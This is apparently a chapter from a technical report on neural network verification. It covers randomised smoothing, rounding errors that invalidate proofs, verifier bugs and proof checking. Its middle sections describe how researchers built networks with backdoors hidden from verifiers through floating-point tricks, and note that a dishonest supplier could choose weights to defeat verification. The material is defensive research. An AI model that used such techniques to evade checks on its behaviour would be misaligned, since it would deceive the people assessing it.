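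Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on a network's internal values. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy.
2. Run the network on all the copies and count the labels.
3. Answer with the most common label.
4. Use the counts to calculate p, a cautious lower limit on the probability that the network gives this label to a noisy copy.
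5. If p is below one half, abstain. Otherwise, certify that the answer stays the same for every image within a distance R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 means that a standard normal variable is below 1.28 with 90% probability. Distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, and p = 0.99 gives R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

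The formula can be derived from the case where a flat boundary, at a distance d from the image, separates the top label from all the others. A noisy copy stays on the image's side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this probability equal to p gives d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the image straight to the boundary leaves half the copies on each side, so the top label keeps its majority for any shorter move. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, meaning that the top label's share falls no faster with any other shape and the same p.

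Since the argument uses only the labels, it works for any network, however large or complicated. But a given Euclidean radius covers a smaller ε-ball in a larger image, because the corners of an ε-ball are a distance of ε√n from its centre, where n is the number of colour values. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 1.16 covers an ε-ball of about 5/255. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers less than 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. However, the same radius lets any single colour value change across its whole range, which no small ε-ball does.

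The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, which is the whole procedure of adding noise and voting. The network alone may still change its answer when an image changes slightly, so a manufacturer who certifies the smoothed classifier but installs only the network has no guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, because p is an estimate. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives typical settings for CIFAR-10, with 100 noisy copies to choose the label, 10,000 more to estimate p, and a 0.1% chance of overestimating it. Anyone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to ten unjustified certificates. Each certificate takes 10,100 runs of the network, so certifying every image from a camera that delivers 30 a second would take about 300,000 runs a second. Answering without a certificate takes fewer copies, but the majority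 vote in a small sample can differ from the majority that the theorem describes.

More samples extend the radius only slowly. If all 10,000 copies receive the same label, p is 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. With 100,000 matching copies, the radius is 3.8σ. A larger σ extends the radius directly but makes the images harder to recognise, so the network must learn to classify noisy images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* trains its networks with σ = 0.25 for this reason.

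### Guarantees about random inputs

Some verification tools offer a weaker guarantee that applies to an input drawn at random from the perturbation set. NNV and its Python successor, n2v, provide it through conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample to set limits on the next case. The simplest version draws n random inputs, runs the network on each and records the lowest margin. If the next input comes from the same distribution, the chance that its margin is even lower is at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 inputs was equally likely to have the lowest margin. The calculation does not involve the number of neurons, so the method suits networks too large for proof.

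A guarantee from random sampling can be correct even when the network is unsafe. With c = 0.499, the two-neuron network is unsafe because y is negative for x between 0.499 and 0.501, which is 0.1% of the inputs. A sample of 99 random inputs misses this interval about 91% of the time. The method would then give a positive limit that the next random input satisfies with a probability of at least 99%.

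An attacker does not choose inputs at random, and Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise does far less harm than much smaller adversarial changes. Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but only to estimate p. Cohen and colleagues' theorem then covers every image within the radius. A conformal guarantee has no theorem covering every image within a radius, and it allows a small share of inputs to fail.

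SobolBox, a competitor in VNN-COMP 2026, shows how reliable a good search can be without proof. It spreads sample points evenly over the input set, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proved if the outputs it has found stay within the limits. Its creator, Sarthak Das, calls these reports "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues credited it with 559 correct answers and penalised two, both on the image generators. The method would not have warned a user about either error.

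Quantitative verification, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang mention briefly, calculates the proportion of inputs that satisfy a property. With c = 0.45, this proportion is 95% for the two-neuron network. A sound method calculates it without sampling error, but the figure still describes typical inputs and not the worst one.

### Should a safety argument accept a probabilistic certificate?

A supporter could point out that safety engineers already work with probabilities, since hardware fails at random and nobody expects a failure rate of zero. Randomised smoothing can also give greater confidence with only a slightly smaller radius. If all 10,000 copies agree, cutting the chance of an unjustified certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius from 3.2σ to 3.0σ.

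Proofs also carry some risk in practice, because verifiers have bugs. The organisers of VNN-COMP 2026 recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth. If smoothing has a stated one-in-a-million chance of error, that may be smaller than the unstated chance of a bug in the verifier. However, smoothing software can also have bugs, which its stated error rate does not include.

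The strongest objection to sampling-based guarantees is that the inputs in use may not resemble the samples. A conformal guarantee holds if both follow the same distribution, but an attacker or a change in the weather can break that condition. Failures may also cluster. A car that misreads a sign in low sun may misread it in every frame as it approaches, so the errors are not independent.

Even when the samples come from the right distribution, the guarantee may be too weak. If a network gives no wrong answers on 10,000 random inputs, we can be 99.9% confident that its failure rate is below 0.07%. At 30 decisions a second, this bound would still allow about 75 wrong answers an hour.

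These objections apply less to randomised smoothing, because its certificate covers every input within the radius. It can therefore support the same step in a safety argument as a proof of local robustness, provided that the installed system uses the voting procedure and the argument accounts for the chance of error. The system also needs a safe response when the classifier abstains. A conformal guarantee is better treated as a test result, because it estimates how often the network fails under stated conditions but doesn't show whether an attacker could make it fail.

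## Does a proof about the model hold for the deployed software?

Most proofs about a neural network treat it as a formula in real numbers, which have unlimited precision. The deployed software rounds nearly every result and often runs on a different chip from the one the developers used. The verifier that produced the proof also rounds its results and may have bugs.

### Why the order of addition matters

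Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The order of a sum then changes its result:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

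The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits and gives 1 both times, but the same thing happens at 2⁵³, about 9 × 10¹⁵.

A neuron may add thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library and the chip. A graphics processor divides a long sum among parallel threads and may combine their partial sums in a different order on each run. *TAO* (2025) notes that engineers can remove this variation, but that doing so takes considerable effort and makes the computation considerably slower.

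Rounding can make software violate a property that was proved for the two-neuron network. If c = 0.50000001, the lowest output in real arithmetic is 0.00000001, at x = 0.5, so the network meets the requirement that y be positive. A 32-bit program cannot store this value of c and rounds it to 0.5, so its output at x = 0.5 is exactly 0, which violates the requirement. With c = 0.6, the lowest output is 0.1, and rounding errors of about 10⁻⁷ are too small to bring it down to 0.

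Even a tiny rounding error can violate some properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does. A proof that braking never weakens as an obstacle gets nearer could therefore fail to hold for the deployed software, though the drop in braking might be too small to matter on the road.

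### Attacks that exploit rounding

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard looked for images that a verifier had ruled out. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier built by Tjeng and colleagues, and two small image classifiers. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken an image until MIPVerify can only just prove the network robust around it.
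2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the ε-ball with the lowest margin.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, and keep those that lower the margin. Stop when the network's answer is wrong.

They repeated this for five ways of computing a convolution, the operation that applies the same small set of weights to every patch of an image. All five come with PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 32 images from each collection.

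| Method of computing the convolution | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, ordinary processor | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default, ordinary processor | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, graphics processor | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, graphics processor | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. In 18 of these, the image from step 2 fooled the program without any random changes. Winograd's method, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, was the easiest to exploit.

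The darkened images had almost no margin, so these results do not mean that a quarter of ordinary proofs are wrong. CROWN uses looser bounds, which acted as a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard designed a network for which CROWN's proof was false, and found adversarial examples for that network under all five methods.

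A dishonest designer can do much more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which one neuron adds a huge number ω, its negative and 1. The deployed software adds the 1 last and gets 1. The optimiser inside MIPVerify adds the numbers in another order, gets 0, and treats the neuron as permanently off. In tests on 500 versions of the network, with 17 values of ω each, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time with each of three optimisers.

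A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the network, so another version spreads it over 50 layers, with a typical weight of only about 2. This version fooled MIPVerify with all three optimisers in at least 95% of trials.

They then used the neuron as a hidden switch, or backdoor, in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the classifier's answer moves up by one, so a 3 becomes a 4. A perturbation within ε = 0.1 is enough to trigger the backdoor in any image, so the true robust accuracy is zero. MIPVerify reported 95.62%, the same as for the original classifier.

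Zombori and colleagues suggest a defence that randomly changes every weight by about one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but the two huge numbers no longer cancel, which disables the backdoor about half the time. When the backdoor survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of test images. The defence works against this particular attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

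Some verifiers already allow for their own rounding errors. They use directed rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value always lies between them. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that this is not enough, because the product's value may differ from the exact one. Continental (2026), a maker of car parts, illustrates the problem in a presentation on this research with a sum in 64-bit arithmetic:

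| Order of addition | Computed result | Range from directed rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The exact sum is 2⁵³ + 2, and both ranges contain it. But if the verifier adds in the second order and the deployed software adds in the first, the software's result of 2⁵³ falls outside the verifier's range. Szász and colleagues used sums like this to build networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

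Rounding is therefore a modest risk if an honest team trained the network in the usual way and the proof leaves some margin. The risk is serious when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, who could choose the weights to defeat the verifier.

### Wrong answers from verifiers

Ordinary bugs also produce false proofs. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded these numbers of incorrect results or missing counterexamples:

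| Verifier | Count |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five verifiers had none. Agate is an early prototype that its developer describes as unfinished. The counts include cases where a verifier reported a counterexample but did not supply one, so they do not show how many proofs were false. They may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers generally learn that a proof is false only when another verifier finds a counterexample.

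In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no competing tool found a counterexample to any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs missed the specification by a small tolerance. A property could hold for the specified inputs but fail for inputs just outside them, so one verifier could correctly report a proof while another correctly reported a counterexample.

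Under the revised rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of one program, ONNX Runtime, and check the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any verifier that claimed a proof loses points.
- If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of violating the property, the verifier still gets full points, but rivals that claimed a proof lose nothing.
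- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

Suppose the two-neuron network has c = 0.50005. Its lowest output is 0.00005, so it is safe. A verifier gets full points for proving this, but also for submitting x = 0.5 as a counterexample, because the output there is within 10⁻⁴ of zero. The rule is a sensible compromise for a contest, but a safety assessor would need to know which answer is right. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict on borderline cases can depend on the numerical details of the program that runs the network.

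### Planting failures to catch false proofs

A more direct way to test a verifier is to give it a false property whose counterexample is known but hard to find. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks for this purpose in *SoundnessBench*. They chose a point near the edge of each perturbation set and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the set correctly.

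The final set contains the 206 planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. They are hard to find because the region of wrong answers around each one is tiny. In one network with ε = 0.5, they lie on average 0.00026 from an input that the network classifies correctly.

Any proof on these instances is false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each block of pixels with its average. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 instances on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs on the networks they could read.

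α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, for computing bounds. The library assumed that each block starts where the previous one ends, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when blocks overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. An engineer who ran both verifiers as a cross-check would have seen them agree on a false proof.

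VNN-COMP now includes a benchmark based on this work. It also has one built from 100 logic puzzles with known answers, using the same kind of construction as the proof that verification is NP-complete. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth in future contests. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses instances known to be robust. As with adversarial testing, passing these benchmarks does not rule out failures they missed.

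### Bounds that allow for rounding

A verifier can cover every order of addition by widening its bounds. For a sum of n floating-point numbers, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error in any order to about

(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic. For the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1, the limit is about 2, which is just enough to include the result that directed rounding missed. For a neuron that adds 4,096 products with sizes totalling 100, the limit in 32-bit arithmetic is 0.024. The actual error is usually far smaller, but a verifier has to allow for the worst case in every neuron, so the bounds get looser with each layer.

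Continental reports two new verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of addition. Jia and Rinard point out that an analysis of plain sums does not cover a method such as Winograd's, which does not compute a plain sum. They recommend that developers state which implementations their verifier's proofs apply to.

Another solution is to avoid rounding. If every weight and every neuron's output is a whole multiple of a fixed step, a chip can use integer arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order as long as no number grows too large to store. The verifier must then model this network instead of the original, a problem researchers have studied less. Computing with exact fractions would also remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it is slow, and the proof would apply only to a product that also computed exactly.

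Many researchers still accept the risk. The experiments in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* used 64-bit arithmetic, with directed rounding only when rechecking the certificates for one theorem. Even that recheck relied on a measured but unproved limit on the errors of five library functions.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A proof that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, but a verifier can record the proof so that another program can check it. The record is a tree showing how the verifier split the problem into cases. For each case the verifier ruled out, the tree includes a list of multipliers that combine the case's conditions into a contradiction.

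For the two-neuron network with c = 0.6, the tree records the same split at x = 0 as the earlier proof by cases. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0. On the left, y is 0.6, which contradicts this at once. On the right, y = 0.6 − x + 2r, where r is the second neuron's output, and the ReLU guarantees two things:

- r ≥ 0
- r ≥ x − 0.5

Multiplying each inequality by 1 and adding them gives 2r ≥ x − 0.5, so y ≥ 0.1, which again contradicts y ≤ 0. The verifier may have needed a long search to find these multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare, which is little enough work to do in exact fractions.

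*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains the advantage of checking a verifier's proofs with a separate program. A verifier is a complex program tuned for speed, and proving it correct is usually impractical. With a separate checker, only the checker has to be correct. The verifier Marabou can produce proofs for this purpose, and researchers have written a checker for them in Imandra, a language designed for proving programs correct.

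The main drawback of these proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons, and that storing it may take a lot of memory even for a small network. A proof with 2,000 closed cases and 10,000 multipliers for each would occupy 160 megabytes at 8 bytes per number. Verifiers also tighten limits on neurons as they run, and the proof must justify each of those steps so that the checker can confirm it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies ways to make the proofs smaller.

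### Networks inside a proof assistant

A checked proof can still be about a different network from the one deployed. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by defining the network in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step). They use the same definition to train, run and verify the network. Outside tools may supply bounds, but TorchLean accepts the result only after Lean has checked them.

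For a single-layer digit classifier with ε = 0.02, TorchLean certified 318 of 360 test images, taking about 0.03 milliseconds per check. The classifier labeled 349 of the unaltered images correctly. On 30 harder problems in the style of VNN-COMP, TorchLean proved 6 properties in 14 seconds. An outside program using α-CROWN found bounds sufficient for 13 in 8 seconds, but Lean did not check them.

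Modelling the rounding exactly takes far longer. TorchLean defines 32-bit arithmetic down to the individual bits. One stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a slowdown of about 80,000 times.

TorchLean still relies on some assumptions. Its 6 proofs on the harder problems used Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, whose rounding Lean cannot reason about. The proofs also don't cover programs for graphics processors, and George and colleagues state as an assumption that these programs agree with the Lean definition. Stating this assumption is better than leaving it implicit, because an assessor can see what remains to be tested.

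Proof assistants can also connect a proof about a network to a proof about the system that contains it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the network's requirement once, and Vehicle translates it for the training software, the verifier and the proof assistant. This avoids the mistakes people can make when translating it by hand three times. In one example, a requirement on a steering network implies that a simulated car in a crosswind never leaves the road. The requirement is stated in real numbers, so the engineer has to deal with rounding separately.

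### From the model to the product

Rounding is only one of the differences between the network that a verifier reads and the one in the product:

- **Export.** Developers usually convert a network to an exchange format such as ONNX before verifying it. Some converters record only the operations from one trial run, so they can miss a branch that the program takes on other inputs.
- **Quantisation.** Rounding the weights saves memory and power, but a proof about the original network does not automatically cover the rounded one.
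- **Compilation and the target chip.** A compiler may merge or reorder operations to suit the chip, and the chip may use lower precision than the verifier assumed.
- **Preprocessing.** Software crops, resizes and rescales each picture before the network receives it. If it divides every colour value by 0.25, a change of 8/255 in the picture becomes 32/255 at the network's input. A proof for ε = 8/255 at that input covers only 2/255 in the picture.

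George and colleagues observe that mistakes at these boundaries are common and easy to miss because the program usually still runs. A proof that used the wrong rule for padding the edges of an image would be a valid proof about a different computation.

Engineers can verify the deployed network itself, after quantisation and compilation, if the verifier supports its operations. Otherwise they can prove a limit on how far its scores differ from the model's. If each score stays within δ of the model's, the margin can fall by at most 2δ. A proof that the model's margin is always above 2δ therefore shows that the deployed network's margin stays positive. The limit δ must hold for every input in the perturbation set, so comparing the two versions on test images is not enough.

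A fixed allowance for rounding error, such as 0.001, would not be safe for every network. Jia and Rinard show that a designer can multiply a network's scores by ten million, which can raise a negligible margin above the allowance but magnifies the rounding errors by the same factor.

### Why an assessor may ask about the verifier

If a proof replaces some of the testing, a bug in the verifier can let a dangerous network through. An assessor may therefore ask for tool qualification, evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its role. DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, requires it when a tool replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies the tool's output.

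Qualifying a modern verifier would be difficult. α,β-CROWN depends on PyTorch, software for graphics processors and, for some problems, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, whose methods are partly secret. Marabou's developers suspect that its false proofs in the SoundnessBench tests came from its interaction with Gurobi, but nobody has found the exact cause. Tests with known answers provide some evidence that a verifier is reliable. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) attempts the more ambitious task of verifying the verifiers automatically.

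Proof checking is more practical because the checker verifies the tool's output. The developer could then concentrate on qualifying the checker, and the verifier could use any optimiser, graphics processor or AI-written code. Most VNN-COMP verifiers cannot yet be used this way, but Ladner and colleagues say their longer-term aim is to require a checkable proof whenever a verifier reports that a property holds.

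## Are the properties that can be proved the ones that safety needs?

A correct proof about the deployed software can still prove the wrong property. Most of the proofs described so far cover an ε-ball, in which every pixel may change slightly and independently. Fog, glare and a worn lens do not change images that way, and critics doubt that attackers do either.

### The case against the ε-ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, criticised more than fifty papers on defences against small perturbations. They looked for a real system that attackers could fool only by making an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers can compose an image from scratch.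 Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

The ε-ball also leaves out some changes that people would barely notice. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle but is a large change by any of the usual measures of distance. Where a black edge meets a white background, the shift turns some pixels from black to white or from white to black.

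Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, question how much security a certificate gives even inside the certified ball. A certificate shows that the answer stays the same near an input, but the answer may be wrong. A classifier that answered "green light" to every picture would be certified on every picture. An attacker can also submit an image that is already adversarial, and the network's wrong answer may then be certified. Cullen and colleagues add that access to certificates helps attackers by showing them where not to search. They fear "security theater" if users mistake a certificate for complete protection.

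The objection that a stable answer can still be wrong matters mostly after release. A manufacturer that verifies a network on labelled images knows the right answers, and certified accuracy counts only images that the network labels correctly. Camera frames from a car on the road have no labels, so running a verifier on every frame would show how stable the network's answers are, but not whether they are right.

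One good reply to the rest of the criticism is that the ε-ball sets a minimum requirement, since a network that fails under a change nobody can see is hard to trust under larger ones. This reply is weaker if making a network provably robust lowers its accuracy, as certified training does. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs.

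The second reply is that the ball can describe measurement error. If a sensor is never off by more than ε, the true value lies in the ε-ball around the reading, and a proof over the ball shows that the error cannot change the network's answer. One VNN-COMP benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, applies this idea to a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical component. The benchmark's robustness properties let 2 to 16 sensor inputs vary by 5% to 40%. The argument is weaker for cameras, because their noise has no strict maximum and rarely takes the worst possible form.

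Finally, verifiers are not limited to ε-balls.

### Realistic changes with a few parameters

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (2018) defined robustness in terms of geometric and lighting changes, and showed that earlier definitions could not capture these changes. Each change is described by a few numbers, and the verifier varies those numbers instead of the pixels.

Brightness is the simplest case. Changing it by b turns every pixel xᵢ into xᵢ + b, so an extra layer in front of the network can compute the changed image from the single input b. Bound propagation then gives a much tighter bound. For a linear lower bound a·x + k, independent changes of up to ε in every pixel lower the bound by ε Σ|aᵢ|, whereas a brightness change of up to ε lowers it by only ε |Σaᵢ|, because the positive and negative coefficients partly cancel.

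Suppose a photograph has 150,528 colour values and every coefficient in the verifier's lower bound is either 0.001 or −0.001, with 51% of them positive. At ε = 1/255, changing each value independently can lower the bound by up to 0.59, while changing all the values by the same amount, as a brightness change does, can lower it by only 0.012. A verifier can therefore often prove robustness to brightness changes much larger than the independent changes it can handle.

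Blur can be written in a similar form. If B(x) is a heavily blurred copy of the picture x, then (1 − t)·x + t·B(x) moves from the original to the blurred copy as t goes from 0 to 1, and every pixel is a linear function of t.

Rotation is harder to verify. To rotate a picture by an angle θ, a program finds the point in the original that each new pixel comes from, which usually lies between four pixels, and averages those four. The new pixel's value follows a curve as θ changes. A verifier can enclose this curve between two straight lines over a short range of angles, and split a longer range into short ones.

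A cruder method records the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the whole movement and verifies the network on the resulting box. The MetaRoom benchmark does this for a moving camera. The box includes every real view, but also impossible images in which only half the scene has moved. This looseness may be one reason why MetaRoom uses rotations of about 0.00025 degrees, which is far less than a camera on a robot will shake.

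*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) handles camera movement more directly. A homography is the change of perspective between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign. The method expresses each pixel's value exactly as a function of the camera's position and angle. It runs up to 89% faster than earlier work and gives bounds up to 7% tighter. It also revealed systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective in networks from VNN-COMP and practical weaknesses in a runway classifier. This supports the critics' point that robustness inside an ε-ball is poor evidence of robustness to ordinary camera movement.

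### A generative model in front of the network

No simple formula describes snow on a street sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore let a second network learn the change from examples. Their generator G takes a picture x and a short list of numbers z, and produces a changed version of the picture. The perturbation set is

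S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

where μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread that the model has learned for this picture. The verifier joins the generator to the classifier and treats the pair as one network with z as its input. In the VNN-COMP version, which uses sheared (slanted) digits, the network has 792 inputs, but 784 are the fixed pixels of the original and only eight can vary.

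The generator's last layer uses the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, once for every pixel value it produces. Splitting cannot make a sigmoid linear as it does a ReLU, so Wu and colleagues refine its bounds only where necessary:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and try to prove the property.
2. If the verifier returns a counterexample, check whether it obeys the real sigmoids. If it does, the counterexample is genuine.
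3. Otherwise, add a bound made of two line segments that excludes the false counterexample, and try again.

For one pair of networks on sheared digits, the largest provable δ averaged 0.104 with bound propagation alone, 0.139 with branch and bound, and 0.157 with refinement.

They then tested ordinarily trained classifiers, each on the first 100 test images that it labelled correctly. The table shows how many of these images they proved robust. The generator learned all these changes from examples, including those with simple formulas.

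| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Fog | CIFAR-10 | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Rotation | Digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Shear | Digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |

The value of δ is hard to interpret because it is a distance in the generator's coordinates, scaled by σ(x). δ = 0.1 can mean a different rotation for each picture and each generator, so an engineer cannot read it as degrees of rotation or metres of visibility in fog.

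The generator also introduces error. Earlier theory guarantees that, under favourable training conditions, some generated picture will with high probability lie within a small distance β of the real changed picture. The proof covers only the generated picture, so the real one may still fool the classifier. A verifier could add a ball of radius β around every generated picture, but this would bring back the independent pixel changes that the generator was meant to replace. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that the training conditions may not hold in practice, and recommends that people inspect both the learned changes and the counterexamples.

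Inspection matters because the generator can fail in two ways. If it produces unrealistic pictures, the verifier may report a counterexample that no camera would record, which a person can see by looking at it. The generator may also never produce some kind of real fog, and then the proof can still succeed without anyone noticing the gap. Wu and colleagues trained the generator on changes made by a program, so their results concern simulated fog.

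### The space between the test images

All these proofs are local, whether they cover an ε-ball or a range of angles, because each concerns changes to one image. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, a verifier certified a single traffic-sign image against all changes up to a Euclidean distance of 1.463.

Certifying 10,000 test images leaves almost the whole input space uncovered, because each certificate covers only a small ball of inputs around its image. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the 10,000 balls together fill at most about one part in 10³⁶⁹⁰ of the space. That fraction exaggerates the problem, since most of the space is meaningless noise. But a one-pixel shift moves most photographs outside their own balls, so the next frame from a moving camera will usually be outside the ball too.

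If 65% of 10,000 test images are provably robust, then about 65% of new images from the same source will be too, give or take one percentage point. This is a stronger result than ordinary test accuracy, because each success covers every input within a set distance of the test image. It still depends on the test images resembling those the network receives in use.

A guarantee for all inputs needs a property other than local robustness, because no useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere. The answer must change somewhere between any two inputs that get different answers. Cullen and colleagues describe a version of global robustness that allows for this. It requires the classifier to give the same answer to any two inputs within a distance ε, unless it abstains on at least one of them. Designers can achieve this by limiting how fast the scores change with the input and having the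 classifier abstain when its margin is too small, but the classifier can still be wrong on every input.

A limit on how fast the output changes can also extend test results to the inputs between those tested. In the two-neuron network, y never changes faster than x. With c = 0.6, the lowest value of y at 21 inputs spaced 0.1 apart from −1 to 1 is 0.1. Every other input in that range is within 0.05 of a tested one, so y is at least 0.05 throughout the range. With five inputs to the network, the same spacing takes about 4 million tests, which is easy. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, it takes about 10⁴⁰⁶² tests.

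For a network with few inputs, a verifier can also divide the whole input space into boxes and map where the property holds. For the two-neuron network with c = 0.45, the map would show the failing interval around x = 0.5 and safe intervals on either side. An engineer could then make the system use a fallback whenever the input lies outside the proved regions. This is practical when the system can check the input by comparing a few numbers with a table.

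### Why nobody can write down "contains a pedestrian"

A global proof for a pedestrian detector would need a formula that is true of exactly the pictures that contain a pedestrian. No single pixel value shows whether a pedestrian is present. The same person produces very different pixel values after taking a step, putting on a coat or walking into shade, and someone half hidden by a parked van is still a pedestrian. People also disagree about borderline cases, such as a reflection in a shop window.

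Verification of perception therefore relies on substitute properties. The object-detection benchmark in VNN-COMP starts with an image in which the network detects an object, and requires that at least one predicted box still identify the object after a small perturbation. Such a property cannot reveal that the detector missed a pedestrian in the original image.

A generator can supply part of the missing definition. Another VNN-COMP benchmark uses one network to generate the view from a car with another vehicle at a requested distance, and a second to estimate the distance from that image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The property is defined only in terms of distances, so nobody has to define what a vehicle looks like. However, each proof covers only a small range of distances and scene settings, and it applies only to images the generator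 produces.

A safety property is easy to write down when the network's inputs are physical quantities. A braking rule stated in terms of distance and closing speed takes one line and covers every situation within the stated ranges. This is why so much verification work concerns controllers, which take a few measurements and return a command.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

A rule about single commands may still not be enough, because each command changes the next measurement. Closed-loop verification combines the network with equations for the system it controls:

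ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state, such as position and speed, ẋ is its rate of change, and u is the network's command. A typical verifier works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all allowed initial states.
2. Use bound propagation to enclose every command that the network could give in those states.
3. Use the equations to enclose every path that the system could take until the next command.
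4. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the set of states at the end of that period.

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) distinguish avoid properties, which require that the system never enters an unsafe state, from reach properties, which require that it gets to its goal in time.

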